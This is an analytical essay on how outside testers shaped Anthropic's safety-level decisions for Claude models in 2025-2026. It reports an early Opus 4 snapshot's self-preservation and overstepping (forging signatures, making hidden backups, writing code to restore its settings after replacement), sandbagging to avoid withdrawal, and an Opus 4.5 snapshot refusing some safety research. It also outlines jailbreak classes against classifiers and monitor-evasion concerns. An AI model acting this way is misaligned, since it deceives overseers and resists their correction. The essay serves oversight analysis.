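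Anthropic published its own finding about chemical weapons that month, in a report on the risk of sabotage by its models. According to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026), new tests showed that Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 sometimes knowingly supported work towards chemical weapons "in small ways" when operating a computer. The tests measured whether the models would help, but not whether that help would make a weapon easier to build, which is what the capability threshold concerns.

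The 2026 thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2, cover chemical and biological weapons together. This makes chemical weapons more prominent in the determination, but Anthropic's published conclusions often don't separate the two. For example, Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5 would give only limited help to people who could not otherwise develop "such weapons", meaning chemical or biological ones. In its summaries, Anthropic mentions three automated tests related to CB-1 for Sonnet 5.5 and four for Haiku 5.5, but it does not say whether any of them covers chemistry, so it is unclear from the summaries whether it has added chemical tests since 2025.

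The safeguards have changed more clearly. Anthropic now describes filters meant to block help with known chemical weapons as well as biological ones, so it appears to have made the extension it was considering in May 2025.

Neither CB threshold covers nuclear or radiological weapons. Anthropic has not announced an end to its work with NNSA, and it could still respond to a nuclear warning by strengthening its safeguards or delaying a model. But NNSA's findings are no longer relevant to the weapons thresholds that Anthropic reports for each new model. Under the earlier policy, a nuclear finding alone could in principle have raised a model's level, although outsiders could not tell whether one ever came close to doing so.

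## Outside findings that changed a model or its safeguards but not its level

As with NNSA's nuclear classifier, outside testing led to changes but had no known effect on a model's level in two better-documented cases from 2025. Apollo Research found that an early version of Claude Opus 4 was unusually deceptive, and Anthropic trained the model further before releasing it. CAISI and UK AISI found ways past the ASL-3 filters, which Anthropic then repaired and partly redesigned.

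### Apollo Research's test of an early Claude Opus 4

Anthropic hired Apollo to look for problems that its own staff might have missed. Apollo tested whether a snapshot of the model from partway through training would scheme, meaning covertly pursue goals that conflict with those of the people in charge of it. Its tests put a model in an invented workplace where deceiving those people would help it reach a goal. In one test, the model learns that its operators are about to replace it with a model that has different aims.

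Apollo varied how strongly it told the model to pursue its goal. With a "strong goal nudge", it told the model to achieve its goal and said that nothing else mattered. With no nudge, it only stated the goal. In one of the seven tasks, it could also leave the goal out.

Anthropic published Apollo's summary of the results in the Claude 4 system card. Apollo found that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any frontier model it had studied, and was more proactive in trying to undermine its developers. The snapshot sometimes kept up the deception when Apollo asked follow-up questions. It could also sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test, when it learned that a high score would lead its developers to withdraw it. But it was worse than the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at sabotaging other AI models.

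Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming*, published after the release, describes the most extreme example. The snapshot, working for a fictional farming company, tried to preserve an animal-welfare strategy. It forged a "legally binding" commitment with fake signatures from regulators, made hidden backups, and wrote software to restore its preferred settings after it was replaced. The software contained a mistake and would probably have failed.

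Apollo did not think the snapshot could cause a catastrophe by scheming, but advised Anthropic against deploying it "either internally or externally" because the model schemed so often when deception was useful. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) reported the day after the launch that Apollo had given this advice about an early version.

### What Anthropic changed, and the retest

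Anthropic wrote that Apollo's findings largely matched what its own staff had seen in the same snapshot. It called the increase in such behaviour since Claude 3.7 Sonnet "highly concerning". It attributed most of the behaviour to a fault it had not yet fixed: the snapshot far too readily obeyed harmful instructions in its system prompt, the text a developer supplies at the start of an interaction. Early versions would plan terrorist attacks if the system prompt told them to.

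Anthropic investigated the fault and found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset containing harmful system prompts. It restored the dataset and made several other training changes. Afterwards, the model very rarely obeyed harmful system prompts.

It is hard to say how much of this Anthropic did because of Apollo. The dates in Apollo's transcripts suggest that it tested the snapshot in late April, about three weeks before the release, but Apollo generated those dates to make its scenarios believable. Anthropic had seen the same problems and considered obedience to harmful instructions the most worrying issue in its own testing, so it would probably have fixed the model anyway. Apollo's report gave it an independent reason. Apollo had also advised Anthropic to stop using the snapshot internally, but Anthropic did not say whether it had.

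Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 without results from Apollo's tests on the final version. It relied on its own tests of similar scenarios and believed the model now behaved roughly like other deployed models.

Apollo Research later ran the tests on the released model. Without the nudge, it schemed about half as often as the snapshot, but still more often than any Sonnet model. With the strong nudge, the results did not change significantly overall, since the model improved on four tasks and got worse on three.

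The retest supports Anthropic's claim that the final model was better behaved, but it fits less well with Anthropic's explanation. If the snapshot schemed mainly because it obeyed instructions too readily, the repairs should have reduced scheming most where the instructions were most forceful, but the rate fell only where they were mild. This may be because Anthropic trained the model to resist harmful instructions, while at least some of the goals in Apollo's tests, such as promoting renewable energy, were harmless in themselves.

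Apollo was also unsure whether it had been too cautious in making what it called a "soft recommendation" against deployment before further investigation and safety training. It said that people had sometimes misunderstood the recommendation and that it should have written more precisely that "everyday users are likely to experience forms of deception". Apollo found it hard to predict from such artificial tests how a model would behave in real use.

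### Why the finding could not raise the level

Version 2.2 of the policy had capability thresholds for CBRN weapons and automated AI research, but none for deception. Anthropic mentioned that an AI system might try to subvert its operators' goals, but only as an example of a future risk for which it expected to refine the policy.

Version 2.2 does mention misaligned goals elsewhere. Once a model can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic, the company must identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing such goals and explain how it has reduced them to an acceptable level. This requirement depends on the model's research ability, regardless of whether the model has behaved deceptively.

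Apollo advised on whether to use the snapshot at all, arguably a more basic question than which safeguards to put around it. It was not advising on the level, and it did not know which ASL applied to the snapshot, how Anthropic had trained it or what protections would surround it.

Sandbagging is the one finding that could have affected the level indirectly, because a model that deliberately fails weapons tests can look safer than it is. Anthropic acknowledged that sandbagging was most concerning in its CBRN tests, and checked samples of the model's reasoning from those and other tests. It found no sign that the model was strategically hiding its abilities. But in about 2% of the samples from one influenza test, a helpful-only version planned to give less detailed answers to avoid causing harm.

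Doubts about sandbagging could only have strengthened the case for applying ASL-3 to Opus 4, which Anthropic was doing anyway. They could have mattered more to its decisions to rule out ASL-4 for Opus 4 and to keep Claude Sonnet 4 at ASL-2. Anthropic's wider assessment of deception focused on Opus 4, though Sonnet 4 did better on the tests Anthropic ran on both models.

Apollo later also found sandbagging in a snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and strong signs that the model recognized when it was being tested. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, according to its list of work, *Scheming research*. Anthropic now rates the risk from misaligned models separately from the weapons thresholds, and it raised that rating in August 2026.

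### The institutes' tests of the ASL-3 classifiers

The second case concerns Constitutional Classifiers, the language models that filter conversations in real time under ASL-3. CAISI and UK AISI tested several versions on models including Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 before Anthropic deployed them. They found weaknesses before and after deployment, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

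Several of the attacks were universal jailbreaks, meaning that one method worked on many different dangerous questions.

| Kind of weakness | What Anthropic says it did |
|---|---|
| Attackers could mislead the classifiers about the material they were checking | Patched the weakness |
| A universal jailbreak escaped the standard detection methods | Restructured the safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack |
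| Attackers could disguise harmful requests | Improved the classifiers' ability to recognise disguised content |
| Attackers could tailor universal jailbreaks to Anthropic's particular defences | Made specific improvements to the filters |
| Software could turn a weak attack into a universal jailbreak | Was still using the results to improve the safeguards in September 2025 |

Anthropic said the institutes' discovery had prompted it to "fundamentally restructure our safeguard architecture", which is unusually clear evidence of outside influence. It has published nothing as specific about any influence the institutes had on the model's level.

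The institutes also had much better access than Stein-Perlman assumed they were given in 2024. Anthropic gave them safeguard prototypes, versions of the models with every level of protection, including none, internal documents, and live classifier scores. It was in touch with the testers daily at critical times.

Both institutes publicly supported Anthropic's account without publishing findings of their own. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credits the work of CAISI and UK AISI with "concrete security improvements". UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the institute received non-public tools and details of the safeguards. Anthropic did not date the individual discoveries, so it is unclear whether Opus 4 launched with the weakness that led to the restructuring.

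### The bug bounty and the public challenge

Anthropic also paid members of the public to attack a later version of the classifiers by trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. An earlier prototype had withstood thousands of hours of attempts to find a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), but it refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of extra computing power.

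Participants held more than 300,000 chats with the protected model. Four teams got answers to all eight questions and shared $55,000, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. One team used a universal jailbreak, another used a borderline-universal one, and the other two combined several methods. Anthropic estimated that the successful attackers needed 50 hours on average, and that none needed fewer than 33.

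These results were encouraging, but Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) acknowledges that they might not apply to the filters protecting Opus 4. Those filters were smaller, and Anthropic had designed them to block fewer harmless requests, so they might have been easier to defeat.

The bug bounty tested filters closer to the ones Anthropic deployed. It offered $1,500 to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, and paid more for methods that worked on more questions and produced better answers. The bounty and other red-teaming found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic said it had an effective fix for each.

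Anthropic reused outsiders' successful attacks in its own tests. The filters it was preparing for release blocked 98.3% of a set of attacks from an earlier bug bounty, compared with 93.1% for a previous version. In another experiment, Anthropic generated variations on attacks from outside red-teamers and trained a classifier on them. The success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to about 0.5%, although the classifier also blocked more harmless biology questions.

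An attacker who gets past a filter may still not get useful help. Anthropic tested this with 24 people who had scientific or technical backgrounds but no experience in biology, and asked them to plan how to acquire a virus. One group had only internet search, the second had Claude without safeguards, and the third had Claude with safeguards and a jailbreak written by an expert. The third group did no better than the first, while the second did significantly better than both. But each group had only eight people, and Anthropic warned against assuming that every jailbreak would weaken the model's answers as much.

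### Choosing a level and meeting it

Under version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic uses a capability assessment to decide whether a model needs ASL-3, and a separate safeguards assessment to decide whether the protections it has built are good enough for that level. The institutes and the bounty hunters supplied evidence for the safeguards assessment. As with the jailbreaks of 2024, a weakness in the filters does not affect which level the model needs.

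But if the safeguards fail, a model may be classed as ASL-3 without the protection that level requires. Testers who find such a failure arguably reveal more about the danger to the public than those who help choose the level. The policy partly supports this objection, because Anthropic must show through red-teaming that its ASL-3 safeguards work. If it can't put the required safeguards in place immediately, it must act promptly to reduce the risk until it can. A bad enough result could therefore have delayed or restricted the release of Opus 4 without changing its level.

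Whether the institutes' results were that bad depends on how strictly one reads the standard. In its safeguards report, Anthropic took the standard to require "significant obstacles" on the most likely routes to a weapon, and acknowledged that stricter readings were possible. It expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten, or at most 36 to 73 days a year. On this reading, Anthropic can meet the standard even if people occasionally defeat the filters, as long as it notices and fixes the weaknesses quickly.

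Few criminals could practise on an unprotected Claude, read Anthropic's internal documents and see live scores from its classifiers, as the institutes could. A jailbreak found with that access is a good reason to improve the filters, but it is weaker evidence that a realistic attacker could have found it.

Still, Anthropic both interprets the standard and judges whether it has met it. UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) reports that UK AISI found every system it tested vulnerable to some form of bypass, so a standard that allowed no bypasses would probably have ruled out all of them. Under a looser standard, someone must decide how many failures are too many, and Anthropic set no firm limit. If Anthropic's assumptions about the safeguards changed significantly, the Responsible Scaling Officer was to investigate and take "appropriate corrective action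 within 30 days", but the company did not commit to any particular action.

The objection is therefore right that this testing mattered. Outside testers improved the protection that ASL-3 gave in practice, and they could have shown that Anthropic was not ready to release Opus 4. There is no public evidence that they did, and Anthropic kept the model available while it repaired the safeguards. It has since redesigned the classifiers again after further testing exposed two broad kinds of weakness. When Anthropic introduced the new system, it said that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for it.

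## Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.6: outside review of the decisions against ASL-4

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025, it also had to show that the model did not need ASL-4. It reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Over those nine months, its automated tests became too easy for the models and could no longer show whether a model needed ASL-4, and Anthropic relied more on the opinions of biosecurity experts and its own staff. It also began asking METR to review its reasoning about risk, but METR's reviews came after Anthropic had decided each model's level.

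### The two thresholds

The weapons threshold, CBRN-4, covers a model that could substantially help a state weapons programme, such as by designing new weapons or greatly speeding up existing work. The research threshold, AI R&D-4, covers a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic.

Anthropic called both the weapons threshold and the research threshold ASL-4 thresholds in the Claude 4 system card, but it expected only the weapons threshold to require ASL-4 safeguards. A model that crossed the research threshold needed ASL-3 security, which Opus 4 already had, and a written argument about misaligned goals, called an "affirmative case" in the policy.

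### Claude Opus 4 and the weapons threshold

In May 2025, Anthropic believed its models were "significantly far away" from the weapons threshold. The Claude 4 system card lists three biology tests for ASL-4, and outsiders contributed to all of them.

SecureBio wrote questions about engineering harmless organisms in unusual ways, as a weak stand-in for designing new weapons. Opus 4 averaged 45%, close to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 41%. But SecureBio's researchers expected human experts to score only about 10%, and nobody knew what score would be dangerous. Anthropic therefore treated the result as weak evidence.

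The AI company Faculty helped develop six tasks in which a model analyses or modifies pathogens using specialist software. Opus 4 scored clearly below the rule-out threshold on four of them, but many of its answers passed the threshold on the other two. Anthropic also found that models could do well on some tasks by looking up or remembering published results, which made the scores harder to interpret.

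In the third test, a single biosecurity expert red-teamed Opus 4 for two days to judge whether releasing it would meaningfully help other experts develop new biological threats. The expert found that the model gave some help in at least one place but was no real advance on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was far from the threshold.

This was the most direct evidence Anthropic published on the weapons threshold, and it came from one person. Without it, Anthropic would have had reassuring results on four of six tasks and a set of questions it did not trust to rule anything out. Anthropic would probably still have decided against ASL-4, because the threshold was very high and no published result suggested Opus 4 was near it. The unpublished results of the joint US and UK tests could strengthen or weaken the case against ASL-4.

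### Claude Opus 4 and the research threshold

For the research threshold, Anthropic relied on tests its own staff had built. In one suite, Opus 4 had to improve machine-learning code, and it fell short of the mark on most tasks. When it had to speed up the training of a small language model, for instance, its best results averaged about three times the original speed, while an expert had reached four times. Another suite used scaled-down versions of Anthropic's research projects. Opus 4 scored 35.5%, below both the 60% mark and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 44%. Anthropic suspected that the lower score was partly because it had tuned the prompts for the older model.

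Anthropic also surveyed four of its researchers, who had each spent more than two hours trying the model on their own work. None thought it could completely automate the job of a junior machine-learning researcher. Anthropic had decided that the survey would support ruling out the threshold if fewer than half said yes (at most one of the four) and the median estimate of the productivity gain was below threefold.

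Anthropic defended the method by arguing that building a set of tasks that properly represented its research might cost more and work less well than observing how the model affected real work at the company. The survey mattered little for Opus 4 because the scores supported the same conclusion. This case included no outsider's published judgement, so removing outside findings would not have changed it.

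### The pilot sabotage report

Anthropic expected later models to cross the research threshold and wanted to practise the affirmative case it would then have to write. In October 2025 it published a trial version about Opus 4, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote in the report that they also wanted to try out a process of internal and outside review.

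The report is about sabotage risk, meaning the risk that a model acting on its own, against its developers' wishes, contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. It leaves out people who deliberately misuse a model, so it does not address weapons. Anthropic (2025) concluded that the risk from Opus 4 was very low but not negligible, and based this on three main claims:

- Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of independent work.
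- On complex tasks, it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next.

Anthropic then examined nine routes to catastrophe, such as a model sabotaging safety research, poisoning its successors' training data or copying itself to an outside server. Anthropic was least able to rule out deliberate leaks of the company's secrets, but it thought these were unlikely to lead directly to a catastrophe.

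Anthropic had already determined that Opus 4 was below the research threshold, so it described the report as "not currently load-bearing" under the policy, meaning no decision depended on it. Even a damning review would not have meant Anthropic had broken its rules. METR could have persuaded Anthropic to reconsider the determination, but METR's formal task was to assess the risk of sabotage.

### What METR asked for, and what Anthropic changed

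METR began its official review on 20 August 2025, three months after Opus 4's release. It received the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review by Anthropic's Alignment Stress Testing team, and the internal evidence Anthropic had used to rule out the research threshold. It could also talk to Apollo Research about Apollo's tests of the early snapshot.

METR asked Anthropic to complete a checklist of assumptions, including that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would hide a relevant ability and that staff had never seen the model deliberately do badly on tests. METR could not publish the answers, but it tried to verify them by interviewing employees who had not seen them. It managed only one interview before publication and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

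METR then asked for more detail on five matters:

| METR's question | What happened |
|---|---|
| How accurate are the automated monitors? | Anthropic supplied evidence |
| What did staff learn about a "deceptive AI" persona in early snapshots? | Anthropic supplied evidence |
| How much more effective compute did Opus 4 use than its predecessor? | Anthropic explained its estimates; METR could not verify them directly |
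| Did training put pressure on the model's written reasoning? | Anthropic corrected its first answer |
| Had any employee reported a breach? | Anthropic said it had received no such report about sabotage risk |

The most important result was that Anthropic corrected an answer it had given METR about training. Anthropic's monitors read the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. If training penalises a model for expressing bad intentions there, the model may learn to leave them out, which makes the monitors less useful. Anthropic first told METR that this kind of pressure had been negligible. After METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure might not have been negligible, so it revised parts of the report.

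Anthropic moved away from such training with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Bowman and colleagues wrote that drafting the report and working with both review teams had supported changes like this, so METR was probably one of several causes. But METR's question did lead Anthropic to correct a mistaken belief about its own model, which is more than most outside testing is known to have done.

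In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. An earlier draft of the review had raised 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version has 3 and 9, some of them new, because Anthropic had dealt with many of the original points. The significant issues that remained were:

- A model might learn to conceal misaligned goals by instinct, without ever writing about them, so a lack of suspicious reasoning is weaker evidence than Anthropic thought.
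- Opus 4 might recognise tests without saying so, which would make its good behaviour in them less informative.
- Anthropic did not explain how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data. If the company had no precautions at all, existing models could conceivably manage either.

METR did not think any of these was serious enough to overturn the conclusion, mainly because Opus 4's abilities were so limited. It agreed with Anthropic that the model was unreliable at long, complex tasks. METR thought that a very expensive set-up, perhaps one comparing a thousand attempts, might get Opus 4 to do hour-long software tasks reliably, but that the model would still fall far short of what serious sabotage requires.

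METR's review is the closest thing to a published outside check on the decision that Opus 4 was below the research threshold. METR had seen Anthropic's private evidence for the decision and agreed with a closely related claim, but it gave its opinion five months after the release. It also worked under a non-disclosure agreement that let Anthropic read the review before publication, although Anthropic made no changes to the review.

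One of METR's minor objections concerned the determination more directly. Anthropic had argued that a scheming model would gain little by pretending to be weak, because Anthropic gives weaker models less access and fewer chances to do harm. METR replied that such a model might prefer to hide its abilities and wait for a better opportunity. If so, low scores on Anthropic's research tests would be less reassuring. METR also advised Anthropic to develop harder, more realistic tests, because it would need them to rule out long-running autonomous work in future models.

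### Claude Opus 4.5: worrying results close to the marks

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 a month later, in November 2025. Anthropic determined that the model crossed neither threshold, but acknowledged that ruling them out with confidence was becoming harder. It had added biology tests since May:

| Test for the weapons threshold | Mark | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio's creative biology questions | None; biology PhDs scored 14% on a subset | 45% | 52% |
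| Six computational biology tasks, developed with Faculty | A lower bound for each task | Clearly below on four | Past it on three |
| Basic analysis of DNA and RNA data | Human experts: 62% on a subset | Not reported | 73% on the same subset |
| Virology trial with PhD-level participants, designed by Deloitte | Uplift above 2, or fewer than 4.5 critical failures on average | 1.82; 8.4 failures | 1.97; 5.8 failures |
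| Red-teaming by one biosecurity expert | None | Similar to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Some credible ideas for enhanced threats |
| Red-teaming by CAISI | Not stated | Not reported | Results unpublished |

The virology trial was the most important new evidence. Participants wrote a step-by-step method for reconstructing a difficult virus, using either the model and the internet or the internet alone. Those with Opus 4.5 averaged 66.8%, which implies about 34% for the control group. If the assisted group had averaged one percentage point more, the uplift would have reached the mark of 2. The Claude 4 system card did not include the Opus 4 figure, and participants had two days with Opus 4 but four with Opus 4.5.

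Six months earlier, Anthropic had treated an uplift of 2.53 as too close to a mark of 2.8 to rule out ASL-3 for Opus 4. Opus 4.5 was much closer to its mark of 2, yet Anthropic ruled out ASL-4. A reasonable explanation is that Anthropic had registered this mark in advance as an important sign of growing ability, and considered it highly conservative. The assisted participants also made nearly six critical failures on average, when a single one would probably have ruined a method. But Anthropic was also in a very different position, because it had built the ASL-3 safeguards before it needed them for Opus 4, whereas there was no finished ASL-4 standard for Opus 4.5.

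The expert also found that Opus 4.5 made fewer critical errors than earlier models and, unlike them, produced some creative ideas that the expert considered credible for enhanced biological threats. Anthropic called this a "preliminary early warning sign" and planned more tests. CAISI spent two to three days on similar questions within a one-week window. Anthropic summarised the outside red-teaming as showing some increase in risk, but not enough to require more protection, and did not say whether CAISI agreed.

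The system card is inconsistent about how close the model was to the threshold. Anthropic repeated in its general description of the threshold that current models were "significantly far away", but in its conclusions it called the decision "less clear for Claude Opus 4.5 than we would like". It attributed much of the doubt to its poor understanding of state weapons programmes, which was partly due to restrictions on information.

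The published outside findings on weapons mostly gave reasons for more concern about Opus 4.5, but Anthropic still kept the model at ASL-3. If the expert had said nothing, Anthropic would have made the same decision and found it somewhat easier to defend. CAISI's unpublished findings might have been more reassuring than the expert's. Anthropic knew so little about state weapons programmes that it would have struggled to dismiss a clear statement from CAISI that the model could help one, but there is no sign that CAISI made such a statement.

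### Claude Opus 4.5: the staff survey

The automated tests for the research threshold were no longer very useful. Opus 4.5 reached the pass mark on most of the machine-learning tasks and scored 60.4% on the suite of research projects, just over the 60% mark. Anthropic pointed out that the model had barely reached the marks, and argued that these short, well-defined tasks covered only part of a researcher's job. It thought Opus 4.5 would struggle to stay on course for weeks, judge situations broadly and work with colleagues as a junior researcher does.

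To support that argument, Anthropic relied on staff impressions and a survey of 18 employees who used the model intensively for programming. None believed it could fully automate an entry-level research or engineering job. Half said it had at least doubled their productivity. The median gain was 100%, which would pass under the rule Anthropic had used in May. The mean gain was 220%, more than a tripling, presumably because a few people gave very high estimates.

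People who use a model all day know its weaknesses well, so a unanimous answer from 18 of them is some evidence. But all 18 worked for Anthropic, which wanted to release the model. Without the survey, Anthropic's published case would have been mainly its own description of what the model could not do. The survey therefore mattered far more than it had for Opus 4, and it replaced the tests that METR had recently advised Anthropic to improve.

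For eight days from 13 November, UK AISI tested whether an early snapshot of Opus 4.5 would sabotage AI safety research. It found no sign of this in its scenarios, although the model often refused to help with safety research that it described as inappropriate or concerning. The institute warned that it had covered only a limited set of situations and that the model might have recognised some of them as tests. Because the tests examined the model's inclinations, they could not show whether it was able to replace a researcher.

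The outside reviews would have been useful if Opus 4.5 had crossed the threshold, because Anthropic would then have needed an affirmative case. Anthropic had not written a full one for this model, but it believed it could make an argument at least as strong as the one for Opus 4, since Opus 4.5 misbehaved less often in tests and had additional safeguards. METR's agreement with the Opus 4 report made that belief more credible. Outside review may therefore have made it less important whether Opus 4.5 had crossed the threshold, but it did not provide evidence that the model was below it.

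Anthropic then decided to avoid such close judgments by promising a sabotage report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the research threshold. Anthropic wrote that from then on it did "not expect our AI R&D-4 evaluations to be load-bearing".

### Claude Opus 4.6: review of a decision that mattered less

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, again under ASL-3, and wrote the sabotage report it had promised. On 12 March, METR (2026) published two reviews of the report, one of the version dated 11 February and another of a revised version it received on 3 March. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the revision, and said it would review the report again if any other change materially affected its opinion.

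In its review of the February version, METR (2026) went beyond the written argument, drawing on its own estimates of how long a task the model could complete and on early results from several unreleased tests. It also saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. By the second review, METR (2026) had received a draft of the internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

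The reviews were unlikely to change the model's level. METR listed the model's system card among its public evidence, so Anthropic had already announced its decision when METR finished the first review. The research threshold also had little practical effect by then, because a model that crossed it would need ASL-3 security, which Opus 4.6 had, and an argument about misalignment, which Anthropic had already written. The reviews could improve that argument or expose faults in it. If METR had found the risk unacceptable, the sensible response would have been to restrict or retrain the model, and a different ASL would have added little.

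The weapons threshold could still have had a large effect, but METR's reviews were not about weapons. Anthropic had warned with Opus 4.5 that clearly ruling out this threshold might soon be "difficult or impossible", so an outside opinion on whether Opus 4.6 had reached it would have been particularly valuable.

METR did examine the case on automated research more closely that spring. Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026, the company-wide assessment required by its rewritten policy, included a section on the subject. On 8 May, METR published *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which makes two criticisms of that section that also apply to the earlier surveys.

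Their first concern was that the survey answers might be inaccurate. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated responses to such surveys. Employees may misjudge how much a model helps them or how close it is to doing their job, and surveying more of them would not necessarily correct an error they share.

METR also thought Anthropic's argument overlooked the danger that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely. A question about full automation can miss this. In the Opus 4.5 survey, everyone said the model could not replace a junior researcher, but half said it had at least doubled their output. Both answers could be accurate, and a company whose researchers all worked twice as fast might develop dangerous models sooner even if it still needed all of them.

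Anthropic planned changes to the Risk Report in response to METR. METR updated its review to account for the expected changes but kept both criticisms, so the changes evidently did not resolve them. The review covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable models. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to which neither Anthropic's argument nor METR's assessment applied.

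## Claude Mythos Preview to Claude Opus 5.5: outside evidence under the 2026 policy

Anthropic rewrote the RSP in February 2026, six weeks before it published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Since then it has repeatedly concluded that its best models may help people make known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) but cannot replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones (CB-2). By September, Claude Mythos 5.1 was passing the automated tests for novel weapons, and Anthropic's case that the model was still below CB-2 depended mainly on people who had worked with it and found that it had few new ideas and judged plans poorly. Their findings probably did more to keep a model below a threshold than outside testers' findings had in any earlier case, although Anthropic has not said how many of these people were outsiders.

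### What Anthropic still determines

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) sets no ASL-4 standard. The company had decided that a fixed list of controls for future models was too rigid, and it now describes the argument a developer should be able to make about the risk. It still uses the old levels for its existing protections, which is why it releases new models with "ASL-3 protections".

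Anthropic's formal determinations now concern capability thresholds. CB-1 is essentially the chemical and biological part of the old ASL-3 weapons threshold. For a model at CB-1, Anthropic promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections, including bug bounties, security controls and filters at least as robust as the first Constitutional Classifiers. For a model at CB-2, it promises protections at least that strong over a wider range of uses. It would also identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and share policy recommendations with governments. It recommends much stronger security against theft for the whole industry, but does not commit to providing it alone.

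A model that crossed CB-2 would therefore keep ASL-3 protections, with wider filters. Acknowledging that a model has crossed the threshold now requires much less of the company than it would have in 2025, when the equivalent threshold called for the unfinished ASL-4 safeguards. Anthropic partly intended this. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund report Anthropic's argument that the old policy had given it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold.

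The current policy also no longer requires Anthropic to make a positive case for safety, which it could not do for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic now has to discuss whether it believes a model has crossed a threshold. It is still cautious about CB-1 and applies it to models without claiming to be sure they meet it. For CB-2, it gives its best judgement of whether a model meets the threshold.

### When outsiders must review a Risk Report

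Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information readers need to judge its conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that the public version omits too much. But Anthropic itself determines whether a model has crossed the research threshold, so the review stays optional if it decides that none has. Crossing CB-2 alone would not make a review compulsory.

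According to Anthropic, version 3.2 of the policy, which took effect on 29 April 2026, lets the Trust request an outside review of any Risk Report, even when these conditions are not met. The Trust must also approve the choice of reviewers. The review can be private, so the public may never learn that the Trust asked for one. The Trust still cannot overrule a determination. Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for a Risk Report only when it relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk other companies already create.

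Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they should not depend entirely on AI companies for their income and reputation. They receive a nearly complete report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have usually approved the report by then, so reviewers can criticise the decision more easily than they can influence it. Anthropic hopes that reviews will eventually be finished before the board sees the report.

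Timing also limits what these reviews can do for a new model, because Risk Reports come out only every three to six months. Anthropic announces its determination for a new model in the system card, which the policy does not require anyone outside the company to review.

Williams and Freund concluded that until Anthropic commits to broader review, it "will effectively be grading its own homework". They were more positive about the rewrite as a whole because they thought honest limits were better than promises the company would not keep.

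### A new definition of CB-2 before Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview in April 2026 under the February definition of CB-2. A model crossed the threshold if it could "significantly help threat actors", such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, to make and use weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. The evidence in Anthropic's card includes expert red-teaming, two uplift trials and automated tests. UK AISI also published results for the model, but they concern hacking and had no direct bearing on CB-2. The model succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks that no model could complete before April 2025.

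On 26 May, Anthropic changed the definition. A model now crosses CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is the main barrier to developing new weapons. It would have to enable a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities to do everything from designing a weapon to deploying it, without recruiting one of the few hundred specialists in the world whom the team would otherwise need. The threshold now covers smaller catastrophes, because the possible damage only has to be comparable to that of COVID-19. But the model now has to replace a rare expert, not just give significant help as before.

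Two weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and determined that it did not cross CB-2. Anthropic called this a "much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which is close to the February definition of CB-2. Anthropic could still have argued that the likely damage would not go far beyond that of COVID-19, but it would have found it much harder to keep Mythos 5 below the old threshold than the new one.

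Anthropic said it changed the definition to more closely match the threat it was concerned about, and there is no public evidence that it did so to suit Mythos 5. But the timing resembles May 2025, when Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard eight days before applying it to Opus 4.

Under the new definition, outside testers also have to find more before they can change a determination. A red-teamer's report that a model significantly helped a capable team would once have given Anthropic a strong reason to declare CB-2, but a model can now stay below CB-2 even if that report is correct.

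### Who tested Claude Mythos 5.1

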